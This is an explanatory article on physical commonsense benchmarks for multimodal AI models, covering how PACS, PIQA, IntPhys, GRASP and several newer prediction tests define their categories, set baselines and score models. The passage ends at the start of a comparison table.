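# Physical commonsense benchmarks for multimodal models: how their question categories are defined and what they measure

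## What a physical commonsense benchmark is

Physical commonsense is the everyday understanding of what objects are like, what they can be used for and what happens when they interact. A physical commonsense benchmark is a fixed set of questions that measures how much of this understanding an AI model has. Many recent benchmarks test multimodal models, which take in text together with images, video or sound. In these benchmarks, the model has to judge an object from what it sees or hears instead of relying on a written description.

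*PACS* (Physical Audiovisual CommonSense, 2022), by Yu, Wu and colleagues, was the first such benchmark to pair video with sound. For every question, the model is given two objects and picks one. The dataset's 13,400 items combine 1,377 different questions with 1,526 short videos.

In one of those items, the first video shows a plastic lemon and the second shows a ceramic vase. The question is "Which of these objects is easier for a person to break into pieces?" and the right answer is the vase.

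An item is one scored unit of a benchmark. In PACS, each item consists of a question *q*, a pair of objects, and a label *l* that records the correct choice. For each object, the item includes a video *v* (7.6 seconds long on average), the video's soundtrack *a*, and a box *b* around the object in the middle frame. In notation, an item is (*q*, (*b*₁, *v*₁, *a*₁), (*b*₂, *v*₂, *a*₂), *l*).

The correct answer depends on both the question and the pair of objects. In a second item with the same lemon and vase, the question is which object would be less likely to stay intact in a hot oven, and this time the correct answer is the lemon. A model that always picked the more fragile-looking object would get only one of the two items right.

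Both answers depend on physical properties, which are features such as size, weight, hardness or strength that affect how an object behaves. Ceramic cracks more easily than plastic when struck, but it tolerates heat that would soften plastic. Other questions are about affordances, the uses or actions that an object's properties make possible. Yu and colleagues give the example of using a puffy jacket in place of a missing pillow, which works because the jacket is soft and bulky, even though jackets aren't made for that purpose. Sound matters because looks can mislead. The lemon might pass for squishy foam on sight alone, and the vase for painted plastic, glass or even paper.

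A model that guesses between two options gets half the items right on average, so the chance level is 50%. On the 1,164 items of the PACS test set, guessing scores between about 47% and 53% in 95% of cases, so a score in that range is no evidence of knowledge. The best model that Yu and colleagues tried in 2022, Merlot Reserve, reached 70.1%, which is about what a model would score if it knew the answers to 40% of the items and guessed on the rest.

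The other reference point is the human baseline, the score that people get on the same material. Yu and colleagues had ten annotators answer 243 PACS items. Each item received five answers from people with the sound and five from people without it. The majority answer in each group of five was correct on 96.3% of items with sound and 90.5% without.

These figures probably overstate how accurate one person is. If five people make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 96% of the time when each person is right only about 83% of the time. Real people tend to miss the same hard items, so the individual figure is probably higher than 83%, but it is unlikely to be 96%. The builders also kept an item only if everyone who answered it during construction agreed, which removed most of the items people dispute. The human baseline is therefore better read as an upper limit for this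 set of items than as a measure of an ordinary person's skill.

### Why researchers test it

The usual reason for testing physical commonsense is that robots handle objects. Yu and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot, which needs to treat heavy and light parcels differently. An assistant that only gives advice needs some of the same knowledge when a user asks what to put under a hot pan.

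Recent work on robots suggests that such benchmarks are needed. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulator, ten publicly available models had to pick up and move objects such as an egg, a strawberry and a paper cup. After each attempt, the researchers used the object's shape and published data on its material to calculate the force at which that grip would crack or crush it, then compared this with the force the gripper had applied. On the six more delicate objects, the models completed 48.3% of the tasks, but only 13.5% without damage. For the egg, the figures were 45.0% and 0.8%. The researchers have not yet checked the calculated damage against tests with real robots and objects. But the gripper commands clustered near fully open and fully closed whatever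 the object, which also suggests that the models did not adjust their grip to what they were holding.

Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven models of this type to find out which facts about an object can be read from them. In the activations for the object's name, fragility and mass ranked tenth and eleventh of twelve properties, well behind category, material and price. Xu then made containers heavier in a simulator and signalled the change either in the instruction ("full carton of milk") or by showing the contents. Most models commanded the same lift as before. One slowed down whenever the wording changed, even when the new wording described the container as empty. Two lifted a visibly full container faster, whereas people lift heavier things more slowly.

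Some evidence links question-and-answer benchmarks to robot performance. In *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) collected 39,600 crowdsourced and 417,000 automatic labels for concepts such as material and fragility in household objects. They used the labels to train a vision-language model, which is a multimodal model limited to text and images or video. With the model's help, a robot planner made better plans and a real robot succeeded at more of its tasks.

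But knowledge in the underlying model may not carry over to how the robot grips objects. Xu compared robot models with the vision-language models they were built from and found that robot training made fragility harder to read from the activations for the object's name, while the activations for the camera image changed little. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a robot will handle objects carefully. A poor score is stronger evidence that it won't, because a model that cannot tell which of two objects would break has little basis for gripping that one more gently.

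Physical commonsense benchmarks draw on three earlier kinds of work. The first was psychology experiments on naive or intuitive physics, in which people predict how objects will move. For example, many people, including physics students, draw a ball still curving after it rolls out of a spiral tube, when it actually goes straight. Language researchers later wrote text-only tests of everyday physical knowledge, such as *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019). The use of images came from visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about an image. The catalogue *Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* lists dozens of image benchmarks, many of them in this tradition. One of the largest, Visual Commonsense Reasoning, has 290,000 multiple-choice questions about scenes from films.

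### How it differs from textbook physics

Benchmarks of exam-style physics problems are separate from physical commonsense benchmarks, although people use "physical reasoning" for both. *Lost in Perception* (2026) describes PhysReason, which has 1,200 problems from international competitions and college entrance examinations, and PhysUniBench, which has 3,304 undergraduate problems with diagrams. For *OmniPhys* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues gathered 15,246 questions from Chinese teaching materials, from middle school to university, and also had models draw physics diagrams. Text-only tests divide the same way. *POSQA* (2023) lists a set of 206 high-school and college physics questions alongside the commonsense tests PIQA and PROST, the second of which has 18,736 template-made questions on ten everyday physical concepts.

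An exam problem gives the relevant quantities and tests whether the model can choose a law and calculate with it, while a commonsense item gives no quantities and the model has to work out which features of the object matter. Suppose the lemon and the vase are both dropped from a height *h* of 1.5 metres. Ignoring air resistance, each reaches the floor at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, or about 5.4 metres per second. Because the speed is the same for both, it does not determine which one breaks. Predicting that requires recognising the ceramic and knowing how ceramic behaves.

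*Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), a survey of AI for the physical world, distinguishes perceiving properties, which tells us what is happening, from reasoning with equations and principles, which explains why. Physical commonsense fits neither category very well, because it needs no equations but takes more than perception. Identifying what an object is made of, for example, is a separate step from working out what follows from that. Yu and colleagues wrote a second set of questions about the PACS object pairs, of the form "which object is more likely to be made out of glass". AudioCLIP, a model that matches images and sounds to text, got 75.9% of these right but only 60.0% of the commonsense questions, even though it had far fewer material questions to train on.

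Skill at exam problems doesn't guarantee that a model can read a scene either. The experiments in *Lost in Perception* include giving models images of the same undergraduate physics problems they had already solved from text alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 13.6% of the problems it had previously solved, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL 72B failed 46.1%. If a printed diagram causes that much trouble, a high score on text exams is a poor guide to how well the same model would understand a video of somebody tapping a vase.

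### The choices that settle what a score means

A score of 70% on PACS measures physical commonsense only to the extent that the benchmark's 1,164 items represent the whole subject, a quality that test designers call construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measure, but nearly half of the definitions covered concepts whose meaning is disputed. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review excluded PACS because it left out benchmarks that require audio or video, but the same issues arise for PACS. They stem from six choices: how to define the categories, which objects to use, how to write the questions, where the answer key comes from,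 what checks to run, and how to average.

The same terms can cover different abilities, so two scores with the same heading may measure largely different abilities. Yu and colleagues divide physical commonsense into intuitive physics, which means predicting the result of an interaction, and common real-world knowledge, which is about how objects can be used in real situations. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) defines commonsense physical reasoning as reasoning about everyday tasks, such as picking things up or cutting fruit, and treats intuitive physics as a separate subject, the ability to detect violations of physical law. The vase question requires a prediction, so it would count as intuitive physics under the first definition but not the second.

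How much a model has to perceive depends on the choice of objects. A plastic lemon is a good test object because it looks like a real one. If the lemon were real, a single photograph and some general knowledge would probably be enough. Wording can also make an item easier. The instructions for PACS question writers give "Which object is easier to break?" as an example of a question that is too simple, because it almost names the relevant property. The published item about the vase is nearly the same question, so the instructions evidently influenced the dataset without fully controlling it.

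The correct answers in PACS are decided by agreement among annotators, who watched videos of the objects but did not test them, rather than by calculation as in an exam. This hardly matters for a question about dropping a vase, but it would for the ball in the spiral tube, because agreement can make a wrong answer count as correct when most people share the mistake. Measuring the objects avoids this problem but takes more work, and it does not help with questions such as which of two objects makes the better pillow.

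Benchmark builders run checks to see whether the items test what they intended. The most common check is a blind baseline, in which a model is tested with part of the input removed. If the model can still pick the vase without seeing or hearing either object, the item measures something other than perception.

The last step in scoring is averaging, and the method used can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a benchmark has 90 items about size and 10 about weight, and a model answers all the size items correctly but none of the weight items. Its pooled accuracy, the share of all items it answered correctly, is 90%. Its per-property average, which counts size and weight equally, is 50%.

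## How the intuitive physics category is defined

In physical commonsense benchmarks, "intuitive physics" refers to two different tasks. In outcome prediction, a model predicts what will happen to some objects, such as which of two will break. In impossible-event detection, it classifies the event in a video as physically possible or impossible. The objects' materials and weights often affect the answer to a prediction question but almost never affect the answer to an impossible-event question.

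### Outcome prediction in PACS

The full name of the PACS category is "Intuitive physics, and a functional world model". Yu and colleagues define it as questions about the result of an interaction, which may involve one object or several. Their examples use a vase and a ball of paper. The easy question, "Which object will break after being dropped on the ground?", involves one action, and each object hits the ground separately. The hard question is which object will deform when the other is placed on top of it.

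To answer the hard question, a model has to compare two arrangements. If the vase is on top, its weight crushes the paper ball. The vase keeps its shape when the paper is on top, because the ceramic is rigid and the paper weighs only a few grams. The right answer is the paper ball, since it is the only object that changes shape.

The PACS instructions include a test for which properties such a question depends on. The question writer imagines that the two objects swap one property and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the property is relevant. In the dropping question, strength is relevant and size is not, because a smaller vase would still break. In the stacking question, rigidity is relevant because the paper ball would keep its shape if it were as stiff as ceramic and the vase were as soft as crumpled paper. Weight matters too, since a vase as light as paper might not flatten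 the ball.

The video shows somebody handling the object but not dropping it or putting a load on it, so the model has to predict what would happen if they did.

Merlot Reserve's score on PACS covers both of the benchmark's categories. Yu and colleagues break down their main results by material and by property, so those results don't show how well the model did on intuitive physics alone.

### Violation of expectation

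Impossible-event detection comes from research on infants, who cannot answer questions. In a design called violation of expectation, psychologists show a baby an ordinary event and a physically impossible one, and measure how long the baby looks at each. If babies look longer at the impossible event, the researchers infer that the babies were surprised because they had expected something else.

Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, adapted the design for computer vision. One of their scenes tests object permanence, the principle that objects go on existing when nobody can see them. It works as follows:

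1. The film opens with either one object or two in view.
2. A screen rises until it hides everything behind it, then drops again.
3. The film ends with either one object or two in view.
4. Combining the two openings with the two endings gives four films. In two of them the number of objects stays the same (1→1 and 2→2), which is possible. In the other two it changes (1→2 and 2→1), which is not.
5. The model gives each film a plausibility score, which should be higher for the possible films.

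The possible pair and the impossible pair contain the same frames, pixel for pixel. A model therefore has to retain information about what was there before the screen went up, because it can't succeed by detecting a single odd-looking frame.

Riochet and colleagues turn the plausibility scores into two error rates. The relative error rate is the share of matched sets in which the impossible films have a higher total score than the possible ones. The absolute error rate is the probability that an impossible film chosen at random from the whole benchmark scores higher than a possible film chosen the same way. Guessing gives 50% on both. The absolute version is harder because a complicated but possible film may score lower than a simple impossible one.

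One of the two common ways to get a plausibility judgment from a model works only if the model can predict video. Researchers show it part of a film, let it predict what comes next, and compare the prediction with the actual continuation. A large error counts as surprise. The baseline systems in IntPhys do this throughout the film and score the whole film by its least plausible moment. This method needs no language, but a model may also predict badly because a scene is cluttered or fast. Comparing films that differ only in the impossible event removes most of that problem.

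If a model can answer questions, researchers can ask it directly whether a video is plausible. *GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt that explained that the video came from a simulator and asked for a yes or no on whether, for example, the ball's path was plausible. This is closer to how people take the test, but the result also depends on the wording and on whether the model is biased towards one answer. A model that always answers yes scores 50% when half the videos are possible.

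### The principles and the scores

IntPhys covers three principles. GRASP covers eight concepts in 16 tests, each with 128 possible and 128 impossible videos. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) covers four principles and uses more realistic scenes. The benchmarks use different names for some of the same ideas. For example, "shape constancy" in IntPhys corresponds roughly to "immutability" in IntPhys 2 and "unchangeableness" in GRASP.

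| Principle | An event that would violate it | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | An object vanishes behind a screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant shape | A cube goes behind a screen and comes out as a ball | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | An object jumps to another place without crossing the space between | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solidity | A ball rolls through a brick | No | Yes | Yes |
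| Gravity | An unsupported ball hangs in the air | No | No | Yes |
| Support | A block stays up after sliding off its platform | No | No | Yes |
| Collision | A ball stays where it is when another ball hits it | No | No | Yes |
| Inertia | A rolling ball turns although nothing touches it | No | No | Yes |

The principles overlap in practice. In one GRASP test, a ball passes out of sight and ends up on the far side of a barrier. The video doesn't show whether the ball went through the barrier, which would violate solidity, or jumped past it, which would violate continuity.

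#### IntPhys

IntPhys has 3,600 test films for each principle. Riochet and colleagues recruited 540 people online to rate films from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). When the impossible event happened in plain view, people's error rate was 18% for permanence, 22% for shape and 28% for continuity. When it happened behind a screen, the error rate was 30% for both permanence and shape, and 47% for continuity, so people were close to guessing on hidden breaks in an object's path. Riochet and colleagues attribute such mistakes to limited attention. For instance, viewers may have compared only the beginning and end of films where an object disappeared and then returned.

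The baseline models learned from 15,000 films of possible events. One of them, trained to predict 35 frames ahead, had a relative error rate of 7% for permanence violations in plain view and 52% for hidden ones. Its absolute error rate on the visible films was 37%. This is the fairer figure to compare with the human error rate of 18%, because people judged one film at a time.

Later video models did far better on IntPhys. Bordes and colleagues list a score of 98.3% for V-JEPA, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos in an abstract representation instead of pixel by pixel. They built IntPhys 2 because the original had become too easy for such models.

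#### GRASP

Jassim and colleagues tested seven versions of video-and-language models available in 2023, and all scored at or below chance (50%) on the physics tests. Some scores fell below chance because replies that didn't begin with yes or no counted as wrong. People scored about 80%, based on the majority vote of three viewers per video. Human viewers had particular trouble with one inertia test because they couldn't see that a ball had bounced off at the wrong angle.

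The models' failure on GRASP is poor evidence of how well they judge physical plausibility, because they also failed preliminary questions about what the videos showed. They could often name a ball's colour but were near chance on which way it was rolling. A model that can't detect which way a ball is rolling can't identify a turn that has no cause. When Jassim and colleagues replaced the videos with written descriptions of the same events, GPT-4 judged 75.0% correctly, while the three versions of Video-LLaMA scored between 49.8% and 53.7%. GPT-4's result shows that a model can judge, to some extent, which events are possible without being able to detect them in a video.

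#### IntPhys 2

IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos, also in matched sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If there is a brick in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, so rolling straight on is impossible. If there is no brick, the ball should roll straight on, and a sudden change of course is impossible. A model therefore can't identify the impossible videos just by learning that balls should roll straight.

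On the main set of 1,012 videos, the majority vote of three people was right 96.4% of the time, which would correspond to about 89% for each person if their mistakes were independent. The best model, V-JEPA 2, reached 57.5%, and the best model with a language interface, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 55.6%. The models' scores are inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result.

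The held-out set of 344 videos gives a cleaner comparison, because each model had only one run. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 56.1% and people 92.4%. Guessing on 344 independent videos would give between about 45% and 55% in 95% of cases, so both models scored barely above that range. The answers are private, so the only way to get a score is to submit predictions to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*. These results date from 2025 and don't cover the models that lead other benchmarks in late 2026.

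High scores on IntPhys did not predict high scores on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA fell from 98.3% on IntPhys to 53.8% on the main set of IntPhys 2, and Cosmos, a model that generates future video, fell from 85.4% to 49.4%. Bordes and colleagues suggest memory as one reason, since objects in IntPhys 2 stay out of view for longer. IntPhys 2 also has moving cameras and realistic backgrounds, but the models were close to chance even with a fixed camera. A model can pass a test of object permanence in simple scenes and fail one in complicated scenes, so these results don't settle whether it has the concept.

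### Recent prediction tests

Researchers have also continued to build prediction tests. In an early one for models with a language interface, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023, *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*) showed models photographs of towers of two to four wooden blocks and asked whether each tower was stable. GPT-4V and Claude 3 did slightly better than chance, but only GPT-4V's margin was statistically significant. People were right only 65.6% of the time, even though psychologists regard the task as a standard measure of intuitive physics.

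The three benchmarks below, all from 2026, test prediction in more detail. They give the model much of the information about weight, friction or material that it has to recognise for itself in PACS.

#### PhysicsMind

*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers three topics from school mechanics: the centre of mass, the balance of a lever, and Newton's first law, which states that an object stays at rest or keeps moving steadily unless a force acts on it. Some scenes are recordings of real objects on a table and others are two-dimensional simulations. The questions are multiple-choice, and Mak and colleagues give the accuracy of random guessing as about 25%.

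Of the 22 models tested, GPT-5 was best on the centre of mass (70.0%) and levers (76.2%), and o4-mini was best on Newton's first law (85.0%). On Newton's first law, GPT-5 correctly answered 95% of questions about whether an object would stay stable, but only 60% of questions about its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 10% respectively. These models are evidently much better at predicting roughly what will happen to an object than at working out where it will be.

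Most of the scores are multiples of one-twentieth or one-twenty-first, which suggests there are only about 20 questions of each type. With 40 questions on a topic, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Mak and colleagues report much smaller margins, but these reflect variation between repeated runs on the same questions, not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

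On the lever questions, written labels give the masses. A model has to read the labels, check which objects are on the lever, and compare weight times distance on each side, but it doesn't have to judge whether a metal block is heavier than a wooden one. Models failed at each stage. Some misread the labels, and some counted objects that weren't on the lever.

Scores also depended on whether the videos were real or simulated. On matched centre-of-mass scenes, GPT-5 scored 70.0% with real videos and 35.0% with simulated ones, although the answer depends on the same principle in both. Some open models did slightly better on the simulations. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well a model interprets a particular visual style.

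Mak and colleagues also had seven video generators continue a scene from its first frame. The best of them, Pyramid Flow, produced the correct final position of the lever in 47.6% of cases, which is no better than guessing between two outcomes. A video generator outputs its prediction as video rather than words, so trouble with language cannot fully explain such failures.

#### BilliardPhys-Bench

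For *BilliardPhys-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of a billiard table with a white cue ball and six numbered balls. An arrow shows the cue ball's direction, and a number gives its speed. The model has to predict which balls and walls the cue ball will hit, and where every ball will be after a set time of one to five seconds. There are 200 scenes for each length of time.

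The prompt supplies the physical rules. Collisions lose no energy, and a ball that starts at speed *v* stops after a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*), where *g* is 9.8 and the friction coefficient *μ* is 0.002. A ball that starts at 0.2 metres per second, for example, travels about one metre, half the length of the table. The balls are interchangeable, so answering doesn't require any knowledge of their material.

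GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 73.6%, followed by GPT-5.4-Pro with 72.3%. GPT-5.5 averaged 90.3% on walls and 74.4% on collisions between balls. Its accuracy on final positions was 86.9% after one second and still above 60% after five. Wang and colleagues found that some models tended to predict no contact when the right answer was harder to work out, which they call "stasis bias".

Wang and colleagues chose the friction so that about half of the scenes contain a collision. If each ball counts as a separate yes-or-no question, always answering no should score at least about 50%. Yet GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7% on this task and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 20.0%. The scoring probably gives real collisions more weight than counting every ball equally would, so the results are more useful for ranking the models than as accuracy rates.

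Position scores may overstate how well a model predicts motion. A prediction is correct if it falls within one ball radius of the true position. In a scene without collisions, six of the seven balls never move. If each ball is scored separately, a model that copied all the starting positions would get 86% right without predicting any motion. This may be why GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did well on final positions despite their poor results on collisions.

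#### DominoBench

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) avoids that kind of shortcut by pairing its items. Each item is a drawing of a chain reaction with ramps, pendulums, seesaws, rows of dominoes and other devices. A person at the top pushes a ball, and the model must identify which of the people below will be killed. The two drawings in a pair differ in a single measurement, by at most three small grid steps, and that difference changes the outcome for exactly one person. A physics simulator supplies the correct answers.

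In one pair, a small ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw with spikes above a person called C. A stone counterweight sits on the other arm. If the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, the ball outweighs it and the spikes come down on C. If it is 1.50 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't tip and C survives. Claude Opus 5.5 got both answers wrong at first but corrected them after receiving the necessary calculation.

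The most useful score is accuracy on the person whose fate changes. A model that gives the same answer for both drawings gets exactly 50%. On the full set of 854 items, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest among unaided models, at 75% each. Four Claude models scored between 57% and 61% and gave identical answers to both drawings in at least half of the pairs. This suggests that they recognised the general course of the chain reaction but missed the change that altered the person's fate.

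Ferrara used hints to find where the models went wrong. On a smaller set of 124 items, pointing out the deciding step raised Claude Opus 5.5 from 59% to 65%, Claude Haiku 5.5 from 57% to 59%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 58% to 73%. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates raised scores by at most six points, so misreading the drawing explains few of the errors. Writing out the deciding calculation and its inputs raised all three models to between 82% and 91%. The GPT-6 models gained less, going from 75% to 80–81% on the full set.

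The last hint reminds the model of a formula and also includes quantities that a still picture can't show, such as a ball's speed when it reaches a ledge. The improvement therefore shows that the models can use these numbers, but not that they could have found them with more thought.

DominoBench has no human baseline, and people might do badly on it too. Few could tell by eye whether a quarter of a square would stop a seesaw from tipping. Everyday understanding is enough to see that the heavier side goes down, but close cases like this one need arithmetic. Although its scenes look like cartoons, DominoBench is in that respect more like an exam problem than the vase question is.

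### What each task requires

The swap test from the PACS instructions shows how different the tasks are. If the objects in the scene with the screen are a brick and a sponge, it is still impossible for one of them to vanish after they swap weight, hardness or strength, so none of these properties is relevant. They are also irrelevant to continuity and to gravity in its simplest form, since an unsupported brick and an unsupported sponge both fall.

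Some intuitive physics questions do depend on an object's material or weight. In IntPhys 2, the ball can't pass through a brick obstacle, though it could pass through smoke. Whether a moving ball visibly shifts the object it hits depends on the weight of both. But these tests mostly use plain shapes and obviously solid barriers, so a model rarely has to distinguish one material from another. It does have to keep track of objects over time, often while they are out of sight.

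The PACS questions instead require the model to know how ceramic and paper behave, but it doesn't have to follow either object behind a screen. The two tasks can even require opposite expectations about shape. Constancy of shape applies only to rigid objects, and the hard PACS question is about an object that changes shape. A model that had learned from cubes and spheres that shapes never change would have no reason to expect the paper ball to crumple.

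Like PACS, the newer prediction benchmarks are about outcomes, but they mainly test whether a model can combine given quantities, while PACS tests whether it can recognise the properties itself. In BilliardPhys-Bench, all the balls behave alike. DominoBench defines mass as density times area and gives densities of 2.5 for stone and 0.6 for wood, so a model can calculate that a stone ball has about four times the mass of a wooden one of the same size without already knowing that stone is heavier.

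### What one kind of score can show about the other

V-JEPA's 98.3% score on IntPhys shows that its predictions separate possible from impossible films in simple scenes. The score is not evidence that the model knows which objects break, because nothing in the films required it to know, for example, that ceramic is brittle. Riochet and colleagues also caution that a system could have excellent physical understanding by this measure and still be unable to connect it with language. A model would need to make that connection to answer a PACS question.

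A low score doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge of materials either. The model may have failed to detect the motion, as in GRASP, or lost track of an object during a long gap, as may have happened in IntPhys 2. A model with either weakness could still recognise a vase and recall that vases break. Choosing the vase correctly also doesn't show that a model can tell whether one object or two went behind a screen.

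Human results also suggest that the two scores are not interchangeable. When people had sound, their majority answers to PACS items were nearly always right, while individual viewers of IntPhys were wrong on 47% of the films about hidden breaks in an object's path. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the IntPhys errors don't suggest that people misunderstand what happens to a dropped vase.

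Some predictions depend on tracking an object that is temporarily out of sight, such as a glass rolling behind a box towards the edge of a table. A model that doesn't keep track of the glass will get this wrong, even if it correctly describes how glass behaves. So if a model correctly identifies the objects and their motion but fails object permanence questions, there is reason to doubt its predictions about hidden events, though not its answers about which of two visible objects is more fragile.

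The two tasks would be more alike if the impossible event depended on a property of the objects. One film might show a ball of paper crumpling under a vase, and another a vase crumpling under a ball of paper. Both involve the same objects and the same kind of change, so telling which one is impossible requires knowledge of the materials. IntPhys, IntPhys 2 and GRASP don't test principles of this kind, although outcomes in Physion++, a benchmark of simulated videos, depend on properties such as mass. Testing the same models on both the films and matching PACS questions would show whether models that answer the questions correctly also identify the impossible films.

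## How the category of common real-world knowledge is defined

Common real-world knowledge, the other PACS category, covers questions about how people could use objects in real situations. Yu and colleagues wanted these questions to focus on less typical uses so that memorised facts would help a model less. For example, there is plenty of text about what a pillow is for, but very little about whether a puffy jacket or a bath mat would be a better replacement for one.

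Both examples involve an old t-shirt and a plastic box. The easy question is "Which object is better suited to clean up a watery mess". The sensible answer is the t-shirt, because cloth soaks up water and bends to fit the floor. By the swap test, absorbency is relevant but size is not, since a smaller shirt would still soak up the water better than the box.

Many households turn old t-shirts into cleaning rags, so a model could easily have learned this use from text. The example fits the first half of the definition (a possible use in a real situation) better than the second half (a less typical use).

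In the harder question, somebody stacks the two objects, and the model has to choose which would "logically go on the bottom". Most people would choose the box, which is rigid and has a flat top, but a box will usually rest safely on a folded t-shirt as well. The box is the better base partly because it is more stable and partly because of what people want from a stack, such as being able to lift things off it easily. The question doesn't state that purpose, but the word "logically" encourages people to assume it.

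### How PIQA looked for unusual uses

The preference for less typical uses comes from PIQA, the text-only benchmark. Each PIQA item has a goal and two solutions, one of them correct. One goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the solutions are to blow into either a tin can or a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band. Another is to find something lost on a carpet, and the solutions are to cover the end of a vacuum cleaner with either a solid seal or a hair net. The hair net is correct because it lets air through but stops the lost object.

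Bisk and colleagues first asked question writers to name tasks and suitable tools, with no further prompting. The writers mostly named things from the kitchen or garage, such as forks and hammers, and rarely the hundreds of other objects in their homes, such as shower curtains. Bisk and colleagues then gave each writer a link to a page on Instructables, a website where people share instructions for making things. The writer used the page as inspiration for a goal, a solution that works, and a "trick", a similar solution that fails. On the form, Bisk and colleagues also urged writers to be clever and subtle, which may have left patterns in the wording. In about 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only one or two words.

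Some items test practical judgment more than physical possibility. In one item, the goal is to set all the clocks in a house accurately. In the first solution, one person stands at a solar clock and shouts the time to another, who walks from clock to clock. In the other, the owner replaces the wind-up clocks with digital ones. Both could work, and the correct answer is the more convenient one.

When PIQA came out, the best model, RoBERTa, scored 77.1% on the test set. On the validation set, it scored 79.2%, while the majority vote of human annotators was right 94.9% of the time. RoBERTa scored 90% when the solutions differed by the word "spoon" but 75% when they differed by "water". Bisk and colleagues suggest that this is because water has many more properties and uses. RoBERTa also wrongly answered an item that used slices of a glue stick as feet for a coaster. This fits the idea that unusual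 uses are harder, but it is only one example. Bisk and colleagues did not rate how unusual each item was, so their scores don't measure the effect of unusualness.

Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) extends the PIQA format to more than 100 languages, and its 2026 version includes results for models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best English scores were 96% on 100 new two-option items and 100% on 103 four-option items, so written English questions of this kind leave almost no room to measure further progress.

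### Reporting bias

Bisk and colleagues expected PIQA to be hard for models because of reporting bias, people's tendency to leave the obvious out of what they write. People rarely write that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow, and they are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green than when it is yellow. A model that learned only from how often words occur together would therefore get a distorted picture of the world.

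Bisk and colleagues also use the term for their question writers' habit of naming typical tools, but this is a different kind of omission. People rarely write down ordinary facts that everybody knows, whereas the question writers left out uses that didn't come to mind. Asking for unusual uses corrects the second omission but not necessarily the first. The fact about the toothpick is ordinary but hard to find in print, while a strange use for a sock may have its own web page. Whether a model could have memorised the answer depends on how rarely people write about a use, not on how unusual the use is.

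Much of the evidence on how reporting bias affects models concerns colour, which is easy to check. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) concluded that the bias inherently limits what text-only models can learn about colour. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022), models trained on images and text did better than text-only models. But the outputs of both kinds matched the patterns in Wikipedia more closely than those in a colour dataset that the researchers treated as free of the bias.

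The case weakened when Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 and PaLM for the typical colours of objects. Their paper, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, concluded that very large text-only models can overcome some of the bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reviews similar evidence of partial success and notes that the bias also affects people. For example, blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the incomplete information in what sighted people say. All of these models are several generations old, so the results help explain why PIQA was difficult in 2019 but are weak evidence about models in late 2026.

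### Whether unusual uses keep memorised facts out

A weakness of PIQA's method is that its writers took their ideas from a public website, and large sets of web training data may include the same pages. Bisk and colleagues thought that models trained on such data might eventually beat people on PIQA, and argued that matching human scores by training heavily on similar material would miss the point of the benchmark.

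*PROST* (2021) raises a different objection, that PIQA's subjects range so widely, from hard-shell tacos to separating eggs, that a model would have to understand "thousands of human experiences" to succeed through reasoning. PROST instead uses a small set of well-defined physical concepts. This makes wrong answers easier to interpret, because a model that fails PIQA's taco question may understand containers but know nothing about tacos. But physical commonsense includes much miscellaneous experience, so a test without it would cover only part of the subject.

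PACS protects better against memorised answers because it reuses questions on randomly chosen pairs of objects. One question asks whether a plastic straw or a piece of paper would be better for tying up hair. Probably nobody has written a comparison of the two, and a model has to recognise both objects before it can use any facts it remembers about them. Annotators rejected a pair if both objects were such bad answers that nobody could choose between them, such as a Rubik's cube and a roll of tape as pillows. They kept uncommon answers that might work.

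### The overlap with intuitive physics

Yu and colleagues put the stacking question under common real-world knowledge, but it also fits their definition of intuitive physics. In their instructions to question writers, they use it as an example of an interaction between two objects. The stacking question also closely resembles the hard intuitive physics question about which object deforms when the other is on top of it, because both involve one object resting on another and rigidity is relevant to both.

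The categories overlap because judging a use normally involves predicting the result of doing something with an object. An intuitive physics question is about which object would give a result with a stated feature, such as being in pieces, while a question about use is about which object would give a result that better serves a goal. To choose the t-shirt for the watery mess, a model has to predict that the shirt will soak up the water and the box will push the water around, and then recognise that the person wants a dry floor.

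The table below applies both definitions to five questions from the PACS paper, in shortened form.

| Question | Is it about the result of an interaction? | Is it about a possible use? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
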